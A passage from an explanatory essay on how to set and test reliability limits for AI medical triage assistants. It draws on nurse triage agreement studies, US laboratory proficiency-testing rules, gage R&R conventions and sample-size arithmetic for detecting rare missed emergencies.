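| Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues | 33 | 10 | 0.74 |
| de Souza and colleagues | 153 | 28 | 0.70 |

In the 2013 study, agreement between different nurses was 0.70, only slightly lower than the 0.74 for the same nurse at two different times. Much of the disagreement between nurses may therefore come from each nurse's own inconsistency.

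This level of consistency would be a loose minimum for a company to set for its assistant. In *ALLMTS*, even the unaided model, which was often wrong on every run, had a kappa of at least 0.84 between runs, though the comparison is rough because the cases were different. Nurses can also be consistently wrong. In the Brazilian study, they underrated the urgency of 27% of cases at the second most urgent level. *The reliability of the Manchester Triage System (MTS)*, a meta-analysis of seven studies, reports an overall agreement of 0.751 and a mistriage rate above 50%.

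Agreement between human raters also depends heavily on the scale and the cases. In *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) combined 13 studies of triage scales for children. Agreement ranged from 0.25 for the Australasian scale to 0.81 for the American one. They warn that weighted kappa, which many of the studies used, makes agreement look better because it gives less weight to differences of one level, even though such a difference can endanger a critically ill child. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, rated nine of ten reliability studies as low quality. In one of the ten, 31 Australian nurses reached 79% agreement on cases of middle urgency but only 60% on the most urgent cases.

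The same rate of changed decisions is also more dangerous in an app than in a hospital. A triage nurse can look at the patient again, and a colleague may notice if someone in the waiting room gets worse. A patient who reads "rest the leg" at home has neither safeguard. The FDA's suggested comparison with a median clinician would need to allow for this difference.

### What the law allows a laboratory

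US clinical laboratories must take part in *proficiency testing*. About three times a year, an outside programme sends them samples, usually at least five for each test, and marks their results. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets different limits for different tests:

| Test | Acceptable result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium | within 0.3 mmol/L of the target | 80% of samples |
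| Glucose | within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is greater | 80% of samples |
| Troponin I, a sign of heart damage | within 30% or 0.9 ng/mL of the target, whichever is greater | 80% of samples |
| HIV antibodies | correctly positive or negative | 80% of samples |
| ABO blood group | correct group | 100% of samples |

A laboratory can get one of five HIV samples wrong and still pass, but it fails if it gets a single blood group wrong. This is probably because a second test can correct a wrong HIV result, while a transfusion of the wrong blood can kill a patient within hours.

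The scoring for cervical smears takes harm into account more directly. On a ten-slide test, each correct answer earns 10 points. A laboratory supervisor who mistakes a normal slide for a high-grade lesion or cancer gets no points, but one who calls a high-grade lesion or cancer normal loses five. On a 20-slide test, a correct answer earns five points and a supervisor who makes that second mistake loses ten. A triage test could be scored similarly, so that one missed emergency cancels out several correct answers.

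These limits have two weaknesses as a model for repeatability. They restrict how far each result can be from a target, so potassium results of 3.8 and 4.2 for the same sample would both pass if the target was 4.0. The tests also use few samples, so a laboratory that gets each one wrong 10% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least four out of five right.

Federal rules for laboratory tests treat precision separately from accuracy and set no single numerical limit for it. According to eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, a laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-cleared test must first show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for both. A similar rule for triage assistants would require a hospital to repeat the manufacturer's test of run-to-run variability on its own system before any patient used it.

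For a numerical test, a standard design from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute is to measure the same sample twice per session, in two sessions a day, for 20 days. The laboratory then calculates the standard deviation of the 80 results. For a yes-or-no test, laboratories use samples near the cut-off to find the concentrations at which 5% and 95% of results are positive. If these concentrations are close together, only borderline samples give different results when retested.

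Testers could adapt the second method to triage by writing a series of increasingly serious messages. The first might mention only a sore calf, and later ones might add swelling, then breathlessness, then chest pain. Running each message many times would show where the share of replies recommending emergency care rises from 5% to 95%. Some variation on borderline messages is understandable, because doctors might disagree about them too. Variation is harder to justify once the patient reports both breathlessness and chest pain, which is clearly an emergency.

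Laboratory limits also reflect what the equipment can do. In the Federal Register (2022), the US government explained its revised rules partly by noting that tests had become more accurate and precise since the 1990s. *Revised Scoring Criteria for Currently Regulated Analytes*, from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), shows that the government tightened the limit for one liver enzyme from 20% to 15%. A limit based on what current language models can achieve might be too loose to protect patients. Official bodies can also set different limits for the same test. For haemoglobin A1c, a blood test used in diabetes, the federal limit is 8%, but CAP applies 6% to some of the laboratories it accredits.

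### The factory convention

Franc and colleagues judged their gage analysis of ChatGPT by an industrial convention. The result is acceptable if runs and prompts together account for less than 10% of the total variation and unacceptable if they account for more than 30%. Between those limits, it depends on the use. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* traces the limits to the car industry and applies them to the standard deviation. As shares of variance, they are 1% and 9%.

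The choice of scale changes the verdict on ChatGPT. The figures for runs (14%) and prompts (4%) are almost certainly shares of variance. Together with the 81% for differences between patients, they add up to about 100%, which percentages of standard deviation don't do, according to SAS's *Average and Range Method*. The study's underlying measures of variation, 0.17 for runs and 0.091 for prompts, also match the ratio of 14 to 4 only when squared. Runs and prompts together make up 18% of the variance, which is about 42% on the standard deviation scale. That is well above the 30% limit, whereas 18% on that scale would fall in the middle band.

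Minitab also describes an alternative classification by D. J. Wheeler, based on the share of variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. A share of 80% or more is "first class", so ChatGPT's 81% would just qualify, even though its answers changed in half of the combinations of patient and prompt. Wheeler's classes come from a tradition of detecting shifts in a factory's average output, which a fairly noisy instrument can do well enough.

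One classification therefore puts the results in its worst category and the other puts the same results in its best, and neither reflects what happens to a patient whose colour changes. SAS mentions an alternative that suits medicine better, comparing the variation with a *tolerance*, the amount of error acceptable for the intended use. For a triage assistant, the tolerance has to be based on the harm that wrong advice can do.

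### Starting from harm

The limits proposed from here on are a construction from the evidence, not an existing rule, and the figures in the examples are invented. Suppose a service answers 100,000 messages a year, of which 2,000 describe emergencies. If the assistant fails to recommend emergency care on 1% of runs for these patients, and each patient asks once, it will miss about 20 emergencies a year. If the service decides that it can accept no more than two, the limit is

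highest miss rate = acceptable misses / emergencies = 2 / 2,000 = 0.1%

The acceptable miss rate depends on what happens after a miss and what patients would do without the assistant, so statistics can't determine it. If a nurse phones every patient within an hour, the service might accept a higher rate than if nobody checks the advice. The number of users matters too, because a 1% miss rate would mean 20 missed emergencies among 2,000 but 200 among 20,000.

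The limit has to apply to emergencies separately, because an overall figure would hide disagreement about them. If each emergency has a 1% chance of being missed on any run, two runs disagree on about 2% of emergencies. If the advice for the other 98,000 messages never changed, two runs would disagree on only 0.04% of all messages. The company could truthfully advertise 99.96% agreement between runs while its assistant missed 20 emergencies a year.

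False alarms also need a limit, because otherwise the assistant could meet the first limit by sending everyone to hospital. A false-alarm rate of 5% would send 4,900 people a year to emergency care unnecessarily.

### A limit for each case

Two assistants can have the same 1% miss rate and fail differently, like the two imaginary models that both score 90%. One might miss each kind of emergency on 1% of runs, while the other always misses the same 20 of the 2,000 emergencies, all of them heart attacks with the same unusual symptoms. The second would meet the limit on the average miss rate as easily as the first, and would also meet any limit on disagreement between runs.

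A second limit could therefore cap the miss rate for any single case at, for example, 5%. A tester who runs a case 59 times and sees no misses can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

However, rejecting an assistant for a single miss would be too strict. If the true miss rate is 1% for every case, well within the 5% cap, about 45% of cases will still show at least one miss in 59 runs. After a miss, the tester should run that case more times before deciding.

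### How many cases a test needs

The same calculation gives the number of different cases needed to check the average. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be no more than 5%:

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

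If the tester sees no misses, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. One miss doesn't prove that the rate is too high, but the tester would then need about 4,700 cases in total, with no further misses, to show that it is below 0.1%.

Most medical studies of language models are much too small to show that unsafe answers are rare. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* tested three chatbots with 40 questions each about a bleeding disorder. Gemini 3 Flash gave two unsafe answers, or 5%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 16.9%. The other two chatbots gave none, which shows with 95% confidence only that each one's true rate is below about 7%.

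A tester can't make up for a shortage of cases by repeating the ones available. Suppose an assistant has one of two faults. Either it always misses a particular kind of emergency, which makes up 0.1% of all emergencies, or it misses every kind on 0.1% of runs. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one miss in three tests of the same length:

| Test | Always misses 0.1% of emergencies | Misses every emergency on 0.1% of runs |
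|---|---|---|
| One case, 3,000 runs | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100 cases, 30 runs each | 10% | 95% |
| 3,000 cases, one run each | 95% | 95% |

Running the sore-calf message 3,000 times would give a very precise figure for that message but almost no information about strokes or severe allergic reactions. Rewriting 100 stories 30 times each would not produce 3,000 independent cases, because all the rewrites of a story share the same symptoms. A sensible test would run thousands of different cases once each, then rerun every missed case and a selection of the most dangerous cases many times.

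The cases also have to resemble the messages that real patients send. The service in the example gets 2,000 emergencies a year, so it would need 18 months to collect 3,000 real ones, and clinicians would have to agree on the right advice for each. Several hospitals could share this work.

To be likely to pass, manufacturers would need an assistant with a miss rate well below the limit. An assistant with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. It would be more likely to pass a larger test that allowed a few misses.

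### Different limits for different changes

A single limit for all changes would be too strict for wording or too loose for emergencies. A service might instead set limits like these:

| Change or error | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Different wording, same meaning | none, unless other software has to read the text |
| Different urgency, without crossing the emergency threshold | no more often than experienced nurses change their own ratings of the same cases |
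| Critical fact missing from a note, such as an allergy or a dose | 1% of runs |
| Other necessary fact missing from a note that a clinician checks | 10% of runs |
| Emergency missed | 0.1% of runs on average, and 5% for any single case |
| Emergency care recommended unnecessarily | 5% of runs |

The comparison with nurses suits changes that do little harm, such as seeing a doctor in three days instead of two. A limit based on it would be too loose for the passenger with the sore calf, who needs to see a doctor the same day but may not need an ambulance. A service would probably want a separate limit for missed same-day visits, perhaps 1%.

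For notes, clinicians would have to decide in advance which facts are critical. Even the looser limit of 10% would be demanding. In the knee-replacement study by Ma and colleagues, each run left out about 17% of the necessary points. An agent that orders medicines without a clinician's approval should fail the test if it gets a single drug or dose wrong, a rule closer to the one for blood groups.

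### Rerunning a fixed panel

An assistant that meets these limits may exceed them after an update. Laboratories check for a similar problem by testing control samples with known results, generally on each day they test patients' samples. For yes-or-no tests, they include a positive and a negative control. US federal regulations (eCFR) require them to test controls again after a complete change of reagents, major maintenance or the replacement of a critical part. Laboratories can't report patients' results until the controls meet the set criteria.

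Before a new model in a triage assistant reaches patients, a hospital could test it on a fixed panel of 200 emergency cases, running each case ten times. If the old model missed 0.1% of emergencies, it would average two misses in the 2,000 runs. If the hospital blocked any update with seven or more misses, it would block about one in 200 updates that left the miss rate unchanged. It would almost certainly block an update that raised the miss rate to 1%, which would produce about 20 misses. It would block an update that raised the rate to 0.3% only about 39% of the time, so detecting smaller changes would take more runs.

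The hospital should also check each case separately. Suppose an update makes the assistant miss one case half the time and leaves the rest unchanged. Over ten runs, that adds only five misses on average, and the total would stay below seven about 40% of the time. A second rule could block the update if the assistant missed any one case at least twice in ten runs. It would catch this change 99% of the time and block only about 1% of harmless updates.

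Laboratories have to test controls the same way as patients' samples. For a triage assistant, that means sending the panel through the complete system, with a new session for each run and some runs at busy times. The panel should also include patients without emergencies, so that the hospital can detect a rise in false alarms. The hospital should keep the cases secret from the developer, who might otherwise adjust the assistant to pass them. If the provider can change its model without notice, the hospital also needs to run a smaller panel every day.

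A panel of 200 cases can detect that the assistant has changed, but it is too small to show that the miss rate is below 0.1% for patients in general. A major update would therefore also need a large test with new cases. The hospital should decide in advance what to do if the assistant fails the panel, because the provider may already have retired the old version. The hospital would then need enough nurses to answer the messages until the assistant passes again.
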